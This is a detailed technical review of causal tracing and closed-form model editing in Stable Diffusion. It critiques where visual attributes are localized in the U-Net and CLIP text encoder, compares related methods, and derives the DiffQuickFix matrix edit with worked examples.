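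With the first cross-attention layer restored, the object pictures still lacked their main object. Most of the action pictures showed the wrong action, especially for sprinting, running and eating. The remaining action in the probe set is sitting, which animals often do in pictures whose prompt mentions no action. A sitting cat may therefore look like a success even when restoration has recovered nothing. A fair test would check how often the corrupted run produces one by chance. For style, the paper claims success and failure only "for a majority of cases", without giving the fraction.

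The first self-attention layer restores style but not objects, action or colour. The copied activation contains features of the developing clean picture, so the failure to restore objects suggests that the layer transmits texture and brushwork more readily than content. The comparison between attributes isn't exact, though, because each has its own captions and CLIPScore cut-off. The layer's raw scores for all four attributes would show how much of the difference comes from the cut-offs.

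The grid sizes fit a similar explanation, since restoring a layer with the finest grid recovers style and restoring the mid-block, which has the coarsest, recovers action. Each position in the mid-block covers 64 by 64 pixels, which is fine enough to record a rough pose but too coarse for a brushstroke. But the team selected these examples, and the up-blocks work at the same four grid sizes, so the pattern needs checking against the full set of layers.

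### Whether cross-attention matters

The paper claims in its introduction that cross-attention layers are not causally important and that much of the knowledge is in ResNet and self-attention layers, but it reports in its results section that the mid-block cross-attention layer is causal for action. Both statements appear in the preprint and the published version. The evidence supports a narrower claim, also made in the results section, that information about the attributes exists in places other than cross-attention. Of the U-Net's 16 cross-attention layers, the paper illustrates one that passes and two that fail.

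The comparison between ResNet and cross-attention layers also depends on what "the activation of a layer" includes. The names in the paper's list match those in Diffusers, a widely used software library for running these models. In Diffusers, a ResNet layer adds its result to its input before returning it, whereas an attention layer returns only its own contribution, and the surrounding block does the addition later. If $u$ is the input to the layer and $c$ the prompt vectors, then, leaving out normalization,

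$$\text{ResNet output} = u + r(u), \qquad \text{cross-attention output} = a(u, c)$$

Copying a clean ResNet output therefore replaces everything on the U-Net's main path at that point, including what earlier layers added, whereas copying a cross-attention output replaces only one term in a sum and leaves the corrupted $u$ in place. Basu and colleagues do not specify which quantity they copied. If they used the outputs as the library returns them, which is the usual practice, the comparison favored ResNet layers. This would not explain all the results, since self-attention and feed-forward layers also return only their own contributions, and copying some of those still led to recovery. Copying only $r(u)$ from ResNet layers, or the full running sum after every layer, would remove the imbalance.

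Even the mid-block result does not isolate the effect of the words, because the copied output depends on the clean picture as well as the clean prompt. In the clean run, the queries in that layer come from a picture in which the dog is already beginning to run.

A later method gives cross-attention a larger role. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) introduced LocoGen, which feeds different captions to different cross-attention layers in the same run. To test style, LocoGen gives a few neighbouring layers the caption "a house in the style of painting" and gives the rest the caption with the artist's name. If the artist's style disappears, those few layers control it.

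In Stable Diffusion v1.5, which has the same U-Net design as v1.4, changing the caption at two neighbouring cross-attention layers was enough to control style or objects. In the paper's numbering of these layers, the pair for style starts at layer 8 and the pair for objects starts at layer 6. The method looks for the smallest group of layers that meets a CLIPScore cut-off, so no single layer met it.

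Causal tracing tests whether one clean layer can restore the style when the other layers receive a corrupted prompt, whereas LocoGen tests whether the style survives when only a few layers receive a prompt without the artist's name. A pair of layers can be necessary for the style even though neither can restore it alone, so a failed restoration is weak evidence that a cross-attention layer is unimportant.

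### Restoring an object without the prompt

In a harsher corruption, Basu and colleagues replaced every vector of a caption such as "a photo of an apple in a room" with noise at each cross-attention layer after the restored one. Restoring down-1-resnet-1 still brought the objects back, but restoring random non-causal layers did not.

Three of the 16 cross-attention layers run before down-1-resnet-1 and 13 after it. (Anyone who followed the order of the paper's list would add noise at only 12.) The three early layers presumably still received the ordinary corrupted caption, in which noise hides the word "apple". If so, the apple could have come only from the copied activations.

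The result shows that by this point, less than halfway through the U-Net, the image features can already contain enough information about the object for the remaining layers to draw it without using the prompt. The features do not have to be intact throughout the network, since the object still appears even though some shortcut connections leave the main path before down-1-resnet-1 and carry corrupted features to the last up-blocks.

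The copied features can get information about the apple from both the prompt and the latent. At the first denoising step the latent is pure noise, so the information must come from the three early cross-attention layers, which receive the clean prompt in the clean run. At later steps the clean latent contains the beginnings of an apple, and by the final steps a nearly finished one. Because the team restored the layer at every step, the test combines the two sources. Restoring it only at the first step would isolate the information from the early cross-attention layers, although one step may be too few to make an apple appear in the final picture.

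Basu and colleagues conclude that the prompt can be "completely bypassed" when certain causal states are active. This is true of the later layers in the restored run, but the copied activations come from a run that used the full prompt throughout. The experiment shows that image features can carry the object, but not that the weights of down-1-resnet-1 store what an apple looks like. The published pictures also cover only object captions, with no equivalent test for style, action or colour.

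### The single causal state in the text encoder

Basu and colleagues report that self-attn-0 is the only one of the text encoder's 24 layers whose restoration recovers the missing content, and only at the last subject token. Restoring its output at "sandwich" in "a photo of a sandwich in the room" brings back the sandwich, and restoring it at "running" in "a deer running" brings back the action. In the appendix, they again claim high fidelity only for a majority of cases.

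Only two of the 23 failing layers have sample pictures, self-attn-4 and self-attn-5, both at the last subject token. (The captions call them the fourth and fifth layers, but the numbering starts at zero, so they are the fifth and sixth self-attention layers.) Pictures for mlp-0 would be especially informative. This layer runs immediately after self-attn-0 at the same token, and in the clean run its input contains both the clean embedding and the clean attention output. Its output should therefore depend on the word's identity, but restoring that output does not bring the attribute back.

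In GPT models, by contrast, Meng and colleagues found the strongest recovery at the last subject token in the middle layers, mainly from MLPs.

The evidence that all four attributes share one state in the text encoder is less detailed than the evidence on the U-Net. The U-Net chart has a separate row for each attribute, whereas the text encoder chart appears to combine them. A combined score could hide, for example, a second layer that matters only for action, because action contributes just 56 of the 1,344 captions. The cut-off is separate for each attribute, so the team must have had separate scores, and publishing them would show whether all four attributes share the same state.

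The paper also lacks a map of every layer at every token. The 24 layers and 77 positions give 1,848 places to restore, but the pictures cover only three layers, all at the last subject token. Later positions, such as "room" in the sandwich caption, are worth testing because they can also carry information about the subject to the U-Net.

*How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) measures effects at this finer level in a CLIP text encoder. The study takes captions that assert or deny that something is in a picture and pairs each with a *foil*, a caption that gets the picture wrong. It copies one activation at a time from the foil's run and measures the change in how well CLIP tells the right caption from the wrong one. This gives an effect $E_{l,p}$ for every layer $l$ and position $p$. The study then measures how localized a layer is by the spread of its effects across positions:

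$$L_l = \mathrm{SD}_p\,(E_{l,p})$$

where $p$ runs from the negating word to the end of the caption. If one position restores the whole effect, the spread is large, and if every position restores the same share, it is zero. Since the study scores image and caption matching and generates no pictures, it does not test the claim about self-attn-0. But the same map and measure, with CLIPScores of generated pictures in place of the classification scores, would show how far self-attn-0 at the last subject token stands out from the other 1,847 places.

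### Effect sizes and independent evidence

Basu and colleagues present most of their tracing results as bar charts and sample pictures. In the U-Net chart, the intensity of each bar represents its CLIPScore, so readers can see roughly which layers score higher but not by how much. They publish no table of scores by layer and no error bars. They also leave out the average scores of the clean and corrupted runs, so readers can't calculate what share of the lost score self-attn-0 recovers, as they can from Meng and colleagues' figures for GPT-2 XL.

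The missing numbers matter most for the claim that the text encoder has *only* one causal state. If the second-best layer fell just short of the cut-off, the text encoder would still have one causal state by the paper's definition, but the difference between that layer and self-attn-0 could be small enough to disappear with another set of seeds. This is a real possibility because faithful and unfaithful restorations differ so little in CLIPScore. The localization would be much stronger if the second-best layer scored no higher than the corrupted run.

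A brief search of preprints found no independent replication of the trace on v1.4, though one may exist. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues restate the finding of a single causal state in the text encoder, but their paper comes largely from the same group. They also attribute that finding to v1.5, whereas the original paper reports it for v1.4.

*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023), the closest independent work on the same text encoder, intervenes differently, by editing the weights of one MLP in the encoder to change what Stable Diffusion v1.4 draws. For a prompt such as "the President of the United States", the method searches for an MLP output at the last subject token that would make the encoder's summary of the prompt resemble its summary of "Joe Biden". It then changes the weights to produce that output. On the paper's own set of 100 edits, the edited model drew the new target for the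 original prompt 93% of the time.

Arad and colleagues also found that the best layer to edit depended on the kind of edit. Layer 9 worked best on an existing set of edits to default assumptions, such as the colour of roses, and layer 7 worked best on their own set of edits to roles and appearances. Lower layers had more effect on facial expressions. They tested expressions by editing each layer in turn for six emotions and generating 50 pictures per emotion.

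These edits are consistent with the trace, because restoration copies an output that the MLP produces in an ordinary run, whereas ReFACT searches for an output that will change the result. An MLP whose ordinary output contributes too little to restore a subject may still have a strong effect when that output is replaced with an optimized one. But the edits do rule out the broader conclusion that every layer after self-attn-0 has little influence on the picture.

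The nearest independent test of the U-Net results is *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025), which uses activation patching to find the attention layers that determine the words written inside a picture, such as the lettering on a sign. Those layers contain less than 1% of the parameters in the models it examines. This is further evidence that a few attention layers can control a visible feature, although the v1.4 trace did not cover lettering. The study patches only layers that combine text with image features, so it does not test the claims about ResNet and self-attention layers.

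## Why the two components give different answers

Restoring any one of many U-Net layers brings an attribute back, but in the text encoder only restoring self-attn-0 does. Basu and colleagues explain this difference by where the model stores visual knowledge. It could also come from two features of the experiment, the restored activation's position in the encoder and the far larger amount of information copied when a U-Net layer is restored. No published experiment distinguishes between these explanations, so the case for each rests partly on inference from work on other models.

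### Dispersed and concentrated knowledge

In Basu and colleagues' interpretation, knowledge about visual attributes is spread across the U-Net, in a different pattern for each attribute, but is concentrated in one place in the text encoder.

"Knowledge" of a style can mean information that identifies the painter or information about what his brushwork looks like. The model needs both to draw "a house in the style of van gogh". Recovery after restoring self-attn-0 shows that the layer's output carries enough information to identify the painter. The information about brushwork could come from the other encoder layers or the U-Net, which all run afterwards with their weights intact, so the recovery does not show that self-attn-0 holds any of it.

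If this reading is right about where attributes are stored, the contrast between the two components should remain when the method changes. Restoring later encoder layers at more positions should not help much, and restoring less of a U-Net layer should not greatly reduce the number of causal layers. Damaging any single U-Net layer should also leave most of the attribute intact, because other layers would still store it.

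Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, studied how the encoder builds up its vectors by generating pictures from its unfinished work. They took the residual stream at every position after block $l$, applied the encoder's final normalization, and gave the result to the image generator:

$$I_l = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{ln}_f(h^{(l)})\big)$$

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose CLIP encoder is larger than the one in v1.4, and DeepFloyd, an image generator whose encoder is the language model T5. In DeepFloyd, correct pictures of single objects emerged between layers 4 and 16. Prompts that added a colour needed layers 16 to 20, and prompts for two coloured objects needed layers 20 to 24. Pictures of uncommon animals mostly became accurate only in the top layers, and celebrities' faces became recognizable only in the final ones.

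The build-up was less gradual in CLIP. The first meaningful picture of an animal was already close to the final version, and later layers mainly refined it.

Toker and colleagues present gradual retrieval as an alternative to the view that a model keeps each fact in particular layers. Their results are evidence against the idea that self-attn-0 stores the finished concept. The results are still compatible with the trace, because the restored output of self-attn-0 passes through the remaining blocks, which can process it as usual.

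The two methods also measure different things. Diffusion Lens shows the whole residual stream, not what a single layer adds, as *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) points out. An early layer can also produce a poor image even if its vectors contain the right information, because the image generator cannot decode unfinished vectors.

Newer work suggests that image generators may need little from their text encoders. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each token's vector with the average of its vectors from unrelated sentences that have the same word at the same position. The average keeps the word's identity and position but contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3 and two FLUX models, the pictures were about as good as those from ordinary vectors, even for prompts that involved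 counting, spatial relations, or matching colours to objects. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that the image model itself works out how the words relate.

If v1.4 behaves the same way, its encoder mainly has to combine "van" and "gogh" into one name and pass it on. Self-attn-0 is the first layer that can combine them, so restoring it might be enough even if the encoder stored nothing about the style. This is an extrapolation, because all three models use a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net. The averages also come from the encoders' final outputs, so the experiment does not show which encoder layer combines the words.

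### Position in the encoder

Causal attention lets the positions after "gogh" attend to it in every block. If self-attn-0 is restored at "gogh", the attention layers of the 11 later blocks can carry the restored information to those positions. Self-attn-11 is the last attention layer, so information restored there can reach the U-Net only through the vector at "gogh" itself. The vectors after "gogh", 68 of the 77 in the example prompt, are still computed from the corrupted name.

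An invented example shows how position alone can produce a single causal state. In the clean run, a subject token carries a number that starts at 1. Each of three identical layers doubles it, to 2, then 4, then 8. A later token adds up the subject token's number after each layer, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. In the corrupted run, the number starts at 0, so every value is 0.

We now restore the clean addition of one layer at a time in the corrupted run. If we restore layer 1, it adds 1, so the three numbers are 1, 2 and 4, and the later token gets 7. If we restore layer 2, it adds 2, but the later token has already read a 0, so it gets 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. If we restore layer 3, it adds 4, and the later token gets 0 + 0 + 4 = 4. With a cut-off of 6.5, only layer 1 is a causal state, although all three layers do the same thing.

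The subject token ends at 4 in all three cases. If the U-Net read only that token, the layers would give the same result, so the whole difference comes from what the later token reads.

The result also depends on what the experimenter copies. Restoring the whole running number after a layer, instead of only the layer's addition, makes all three pass:

| Layer restored | Later token's total, addition only | Later token's total, whole running number |
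|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Layer 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Layer 3 | 4 | 8 |

The example has a limit as a model of the real encoder. With $n$ such layers, restoring the addition of layer $l$ gives the later token

$$2^n - 2^{\,l-1}$$

For 12 layers, this is 4,095 for layer 1, 4,094 for layer 2 and 2,048 for layer 12. The value for the last layer is much lower than the rest, but layers 1 and 2 are almost tied. Position can therefore better explain why late layers fail than why the second self-attention layer does.

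Mlp-0 is even harder to explain. Its output joins the stream before the second block, so attention can carry it to later positions in as many blocks as it can carry the output of self-attn-0. Yet Basu and colleagues report that mlp-0 fails. This may be because mlp-0 processes the restored output of self-attn-0, which gives that output an extra route to the later layers. Or the two layers may score almost the same, with the cut-off happening to fall between them.

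The position explanation requires the U-Net to rely heavily on the vectors after the subject, and there is good evidence that it does in CLIP-based models. CLIP is trained to match each image with the text vector at the end marker, and Arad and colleagues note that this vector can gather information from all the other tokens. *Padding Tone* (2025) reports that masking every output vector except the end marker's lowered the average CLIPScore only from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.34 to 0.30 in SDXL. *STEDiff* (2026) also reports that a single end marker is enough to produce a similar picture.

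*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) replaced either the end marker or the words with zeros or random noise. Pictures matched their prompts significantly better when the end marker was left intact than when the words were.

The word vectors still matter. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points out that Stable Diffusion spreads its attention over the whole sequence, including positions that CLIP's training shaped only indirectly. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) tested what individual vectors contribute. They kept the vector at one token, replaced all the others with vectors from a prompt containing only padding, and asked a vision-language model whether the named item appeared in the picture.

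In encoders with one-way attention, an item's last token consistently represented it, which supports the trace's focus on the last subject token. But in SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, most of the meaning was in a single summary token, and the other tokens were weak. The summary token is presumably the end marker, since no position inside the prompt can attend to all of it.

These studies support the assumption behind the position explanation, but they do not test the trace. Most of the scores also come from models later than v1.4.

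Position cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 XL also uses causal attention, and Meng and colleagues' trace of it peaked in the middle layers, not the first. The length of the subjects may explain part of the difference. In "The Space Needle", an early activation at the last token contains little information from the rest of the name, and the other tokens of the name remain corrupted. By the middle layers, the clean activation contains information from the whole name. Most objects and colours in Stable Diffusion's probe captions are single words, so there is much less information to combine. If this inference is right, "leonardo da vinci" should have its strongest effect in a later layer than "monet", which anyone could check with the existing captions.

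### Unequal interventions

Restoring an encoder layer at one token copies 768 numbers once. The U-Net's smallest grid, in the mid-block, has 64 positions with 1,280 numbers each, so restoring one mid-block layer copies 81,920 numbers at every step, or about 4.1 million over 50 steps. The U-Net receives the entire prompt as 59,136 numbers, fewer than are copied in a single step.

Those numbers come from the clean picture as it takes shape, so many U-Net layers may pass the test because they carry that picture, not because they each store something about van Gogh.

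The U-Net can recover objects from down-1-resnet-1 even when its later cross-attention layers receive only noise, which shows that clean image features can substitute for the prompt.

Copying more information may help a layer restore an attribute, but the content of that information must matter too. The first cross-attention layer has the same output size as the first self-attention layer, on the same 64-by-64 grid, yet restoring it does not bring back objects. Restoring the mid-block cross-attention layer brings back action but not the other attributes.

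The imbalance would be even greater if the team copied the whole running sum at the ResNet layers, which is the easier test in the invented example. A U-Net layer could then pass even though an encoder layer that added just as much information would fail.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Restoration tests *sufficiency*. Testing *necessity* takes the opposite intervention, noising, which removes one clean activation from an otherwise clean run.

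Restoring a layer and removing it can give opposite results. If either of two layers is enough to produce a style, restoring one brings the style back, but removing one changes nothing. If the style needs both layers, removing one destroys it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

In the invented example with three layers, the two tests agree because every step is a simple sum. Removing what layer 1, 2 or 3 adds in the clean run lowers the later token's value of 14 by 7, 6 or 4, the same amounts that restoration recovers. Neither the encoder nor the U-Net is that simple, so each needs both tests.

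Kaplan and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the text vectors of FLUX.1-schnell, which uses T5. One or two of an item's tokens were usually enough to produce it. When they removed the tokens that could not produce the item alone, about 98% of the pictures that had matched their prompts still did. Over 339 prompts, the share of matching pictures rose from 83.5% to 87.0%. So in that model, a few tokens were sufficient and most others were unnecessary.

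In v1.4, the U-Net has many sufficient layers. This suggests that most of them are not individually necessary, since another layer could supply the same information, but this is a prediction and not a measured result.

The single causal state in the encoder may not be necessary either. The style might survive if an experimenter put the corrupted output of self-attn-0 at "gogh" into a clean run. The clean embedding of "gogh" would still be in the residual stream, available to every later layer, and the later positions would already have attended to it in the first block.

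### LocoGen: changing the prompt at a few layers

LocoGen comes closer to testing necessity. It replaces the prompt vectors that a few neighbouring cross-attention layers use to compute their keys and values. To test style, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues use a replacement prompt for a painting, with no style specified. For objects, they replace "snoopy" with "dog" or "r2d2" with "robot". They also test facts, such as who appears for "the President of the United States", using "Joe Biden" as the replacement.

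The search works as follows.

1. Choose a number of neighbouring layers, $m$. With $m = 2$ there are 15 possible pairs among the 16 layers.
2. For each pair, generate pictures for a set of prompts while those two layers receive the replacement.
3. For style and objects, find the pair whose pictures have the lowest average CLIPScore against the original prompts. For facts, find the pair with the highest score against the replacements.
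4. Use the smallest $m$ for which the score passes a threshold.

In v1.5, the pair of layers starting at layer 6 controls both facts and objects. The pair starting at layer 8 controls van Gogh's style, and changing more than two layers lowered the score for that style only slightly further.

The paper numbers its layers inconsistently. One list gives the key and value matrices separate numbers from 0 to 31, but the search treats each cross-attention layer as one unit. The team tested groups of up to nine layers starting at layer 8, which fits a count from 1 to 16. On that count, the style pair is the first two cross-attention layers in the up-blocks. The pair for objects and facts is the last cross-attention layer in the down-blocks and the one in the mid-block.

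The trace, by contrast, found that the mid-block cross-attention layer was causal for action but not for objects. The layer may therefore help control objects without being able to restore an object by itself. The comparison is inexact because LocoGen used mainly named characters such as Snoopy, the trace used everyday objects such as vases, and the model versions differ.

Whether style is "distributed" in the U-Net thus depends on the intervention. Restoration detects information about the style in many layers, while LocoGen can weaken the style by changing the text at only two. These results are compatible, because the artist's name may have its main effect at two layers, after which the resulting image features spread to every later layer and, through the latent, to the next step. LocoGen locates where the model uses the name, so knowledge of the style's appearance could still be spread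 across the U-Net.

The control is also incomplete. Five people rated 132 pairs of pictures from four models on a scale from 1, for no change, to 5, for a complete change. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues count any rating above 1 as a success, which gives a rate of 92.58%. The separate ratings show how strong the changes were:

| Attribute | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 3 or higher | Rated 4 or higher | Rated 5 |
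|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.28% | 63.61% | 37.50% | 13.89% |
| Objects | 92.22% | 81.11% | 62.22% | 39.44% |
| Facts | 100.00% | 95.83% | 86.67% | 59.17% |

Style usually weakened but didn't disappear, so the other layers can probably still supply some of it. The figures by attribute are for all four models combined. For Stable Diffusion v1 alone, 32.73% of ratings across the attributes were a 5.

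LocoGen tests more than necessity, because the replacement prompt adds content as well as removing it. When Joe Biden appears even though the other 14 layers still receive "the President of the United States", the two changed layers were sufficient to introduce him. For style, the replacement prompt's request for a painting may itself push the picture away from van Gogh. Giving the two layers the vectors of an empty prompt would remove the name without adding a substitute, but it would also remove the house from those layers.

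### Whether LocoGen measures a direct effect

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues describe LocoGen as measuring the direct effect of the chosen layers, whereas causal tracing measures indirect effects. Pearl's definitions do not support this description of LocoGen.

The experimenter would have to hold all the later layers (the mediators) at their original activations to isolate the direct effect of two cross-attention layers on the picture. LocoGen instead lets the later layers respond to the altered image features, and each new denoising step starts from an altered latent.

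LocoGen actually fits the definition of an indirect effect. Let $x$ be the prompt that names the artist, $x^*$ the replacement prompt, and $Z$ the keys and values in the chosen layers. If $Y$ is the picture's score, LocoGen keeps $x$ everywhere except in $Z$, which takes its values from $x^*$. The change in the score is

$$E(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}) - E(Y_x) = \mathrm{NIE}(x^*, x)$$

This is the reverse indirect effect in Pearl's rule for the total effect. Causal tracing instead starts with a corrupted prompt as $x^*$ and measures $\mathrm{NIE}(x, x^*)$. Both methods measure indirect effects, but in opposite directions and through different mediators. The direction can change the answer, as in Pearl's example of a patient whose drug works only with aspirin.

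If $Z$ included the keys and values of all 16 layers, the prompt could affect the U-Net only through $Z$, so the indirect effect would equal the total effect of changing the prompt.

Cross-attention keys and values depend only on the text, so swapping them cannot copy features from a finished or half-finished picture. LocoGen therefore avoids the main problem with restoring U-Net activations, and its result is better evidence about where the U-Net uses the words of the prompt.

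### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Several changes to the trace would help distinguish the explanations. The predictions below are inferences, and a dash means the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Experiment | Concentrated or dispersed storage | Position in the encoder | Unequal interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore one encoder layer at "gogh" and at every later position | Self-attn-0 remains the only causal layer | More layers pass | More layers pass |
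| Restore self-attn-0 at "gogh", but hold later positions at their corrupted values | – | The style mostly fails to return | – |
| Compare the scores of all 24 encoder layers without a cut-off | A sharp drop after self-attn-0 | A decline with depth | – |
| Restore only the prompt's immediate effect in each U-Net layer | Many layers still pass | – | Far fewer layers pass |

Restoring an encoder layer at every position from "gogh" onwards would bring the encoder test closer to the U-Net test, which copies a layer across the whole image grid. If several encoder layers then passed, the finding of a single causal state would be due at least partly to restoring only one token. The experiment could not show whether the difference came from giving later positions clean information or from copying more numbers, because it would do both.

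Holding the later positions fixed would separate them. The experimenter would restore self-attn-0 at "gogh", let that position run through the remaining blocks as usual, and give the U-Net the resulting vector along with the corrupted vectors from every later position. The restoration would be the same size as before, so any loss of recovery would come from blocking the route through later tokens. A second run could keep the improved vectors at the later positions and replace the one at "gogh" with its corrupted version.

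For the U-Net, the experimenter could compute each clean activation from the restored run's current latent instead of copying it from the clean run. This would transfer the prompt's effect at that step without bringing in features from a separate clean picture. The first self-attention layer would necessarily fail this test, so the useful result would be how many of the other causal layers still passed. The latent would still contain features from earlier restored steps, but these would have come from the prompt through the restored layer.

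LocoGen also needs a matching test of sufficiency. The experimenter would give an artist's name, such as van Gogh's, to only two cross-attention layers and the replacement prompt to the other 14. If the artist's style appeared, those two layers would be enough to introduce it. If it did not, they would control the style only together with other layers that received the name. Testing all 15 neighbouring pairs on the 560 style captions would take 8,400 pictures per seed, far fewer than the full trace requires.

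## Editing the first self-attention layer in closed form

DiffQuickFix changes what Stable Diffusion generates for a chosen phrase by replacing a single matrix in the text encoder. Basu and colleagues chose a matrix in self-attn-0 based on the causal trace, reasoning that if this layer carries the identity of an artist or object to the rest of the model, changing it should change the picture. The method computes the new matrix directly from a formula, so it needs no training images or gradient steps.

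### The steps of an edit

Self-attn-0 has four weight matrices, one each for the queries, keys, values and output. DiffQuickFix changes only the output matrix, which is 768 by 768, or 589,824 parameters. In *Interpretable Generative AI*, a set of slides about the work, Basu puts this at 0.06% of the parameters. That implies a total of about 983 million, roughly the U-Net and the text encoder together.

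Removing van Gogh's style takes five steps.

1. Choose a source phrase, "Van Gogh", and a target phrase, "Painting".
2. Run each phrase through the token embeddings and the attention operation of self-attn-0, and stop before the output matrix. Keep the vector at the last subject token, which is "gogh" in the source and "painting" in the target. Call the source vector $k$ and the target vector $u$.
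3. Multiply $u$ by the original output matrix $W'$. The result, $v = W'u$, is what the layer normally produces for "Painting".
4. Solve for a new matrix $W$ that turns $k$ into something close to $v$ but differs little from $W'$.
5. Put $W$ in place of $W'$ and use the model as usual.

Basu and colleagues call $k$ a key and $v$ a value, as in a lookup table. These are different from the keys and values inside the attention operation, which the edit does not change.

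The method uses the last subject token because it is the first position where attention can combine the whole name. For example, the vector at "van" is the same in "van gogh" and "van morrison". Each phrase in an edit contributes one vector, so the two phrases can have different numbers of tokens.

CLIP's attention layers also add a constant bias vector after the output matrix. The published equations omit it. An implementer should compute $v$ without the bias, because otherwise the edited layer would add it twice.

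The edit leaves the embedding of "gogh" in the residual stream, so the first MLP receives this embedding together with an attention output for "painting". This combination did not occur in CLIP's training. Later layers could in principle still recover the name from the embedding.

### Solving for the new matrix

With $N$ pairs of phrases, Basu and colleagues choose the matrix that minimizes

$$L(W) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W' \rVert^2$$

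The sum measures how far the output for each source phrase is from its target. The last term adds up the squared changes to all 589,824 entries of the matrix, and the positive number $\lambda$ determines how much those changes count. This is *ridge regression*, a standard way to fit a linear model, except that it pulls the weights towards their original values instead of towards zero.

At the minimum, the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero:

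$$2\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W k_i - v_i)\,k_i^{\top} + 2\lambda\,(W - W') = 0$$

Dividing by 2 and moving the terms that contain $W$ to the left gives

$$W\Big(\lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i k_i^{\top}\Big) = \lambda W' + \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Here $I$ is the 768-by-768 identity matrix, and each product $k_i k_i^{\top}$ is also a 768-by-768 matrix. The matrix in brackets always has an inverse, because for any nonzero vector $x$ the quantity $\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2 + \sum_i (k_i \cdot x)^2$ is positive. Multiplying both sides by that inverse gives the published solution:

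$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i k_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The objective is a bowl-shaped function of $W$ with one lowest point, so no other matrix does better.

For a single pair, the solution simplifies to a form that needs no matrix inverse. If $q$ is any vector that reaches the output matrix, from any token of any prompt, the edited matrix turns it into

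$$Wq = W'q + \frac{k \cdot q}{\lambda + \lVert k \rVert^2}\,(v - W'k)$$

The edit therefore always shifts the output in the same direction, from the old output for "Van Gogh" towards the output for "Painting". The size of the shift depends on the overlap $k \cdot q$ between the source phrase's vector $k$ and the input vector $q$.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that the vectors have two numbers instead of 768, and let

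$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the new matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\1&0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.09&0\\0.91&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The table shows what happens to three inputs at different values of $\lambda$. The labels are only for illustration, and "Monet" stands for any phrase whose vector overlaps with that of "Van Gogh".

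| $\lambda$ | "Van Gogh" (1, 0) | "Monet" (0.8, 0.6) | "Painting" (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| 0.1 | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.07, 1.33) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 1.0) | (0, 1) |
| 10 | (0.91, 0.09) | (0.73, 0.67) | (0, 1) |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, "Van Gogh" moves 91% of the way to its target, and at $\lambda = 1$ it moves halfway. The fraction is $\lVert k\rVert^2/(\lambda + \lVert k\rVert^2)$, so the effect of $\lambda$ depends on the length of $k$. If $k$ had length 10 instead of 1, $\lambda = 1$ would move "Van Gogh" 99% of the way. The paper gives no value for $\lambda$. A replication should report both $\lambda$ and $\lVert k\rVert^2$.

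"Painting" does not overlap with "Van Gogh" in this example, so its output stays the same at every edit strength. "Monet" overlaps heavily, so its output changes a lot even though the edit was not meant to affect it. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it overshoots the target because the edit adds to the 0.6 it already had in the second direction.

Raising $\lambda$ reduces the side effect, but only by weakening the whole edit. "Monet" moves 0.8 times as far as "Van Gogh" whatever the value of $\lambda$. For a single pair, $\lambda$ therefore affects the strength of the edit but not its selectivity. Selectivity depends on how much the vectors of different phrases overlap.

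Some overlap is likely in the real encoder. CLIP's value vectors include a constant bias, and because the attention weights sum to 1, this bias adds the same vector to the attention result at every position. Every token can also attend to the start marker. If two vectors of length 1 have an overlap of 0.5, editing one at $\lambda = 0.1$ moves the other's output by 45% of the distance between the old and target outputs. Basu and colleagues report almost no change in the scores of nine other concepts, which suggests either that the overlaps are smaller than this or that they have little effect on the pictures.

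An experimenter can measure the overlaps before generating any pictures by running a few thousand ordinary phrases through the first attention operation and computing $k \cdot q/(\lambda + \lVert k \rVert^2)$ for each. This would identify the phrases that the edit is most likely to damage.

The edited matrix also acts at all 77 positions of every prompt, whereas the trace restored self-attn-0 at only one position. In "a house in the style of van gogh", the end marker and padding attend to "gogh" in the first block, so their vectors contain some of its information and the edit changes them too. The empty prompt used for classifier-free guidance passes through the same matrix. If its vectors overlap with $k$, the edit also shifts the baseline that guidance compares the prompt against.

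### Prompts longer than the source phrase

The formula also indicates how well an edit should carry over from the phrase "Van Gogh" to a full prompt. In the phrase alone, "gogh" is at position 3 and can attend only to the start marker, "van" and itself. In "a house in the style of van gogh" it is at position 9 and can attend to six more words. Its attention result is therefore a different vector in the full prompt, and the edit applies there only to the extent that this vector overlaps with the one from the phrase. If both vectors had length 1 and their dot product were 0.7, the edit at $\lambda = 0.1$ would apply 64% of the full change in the longer prompt, compared with 91% for the phrase alone.

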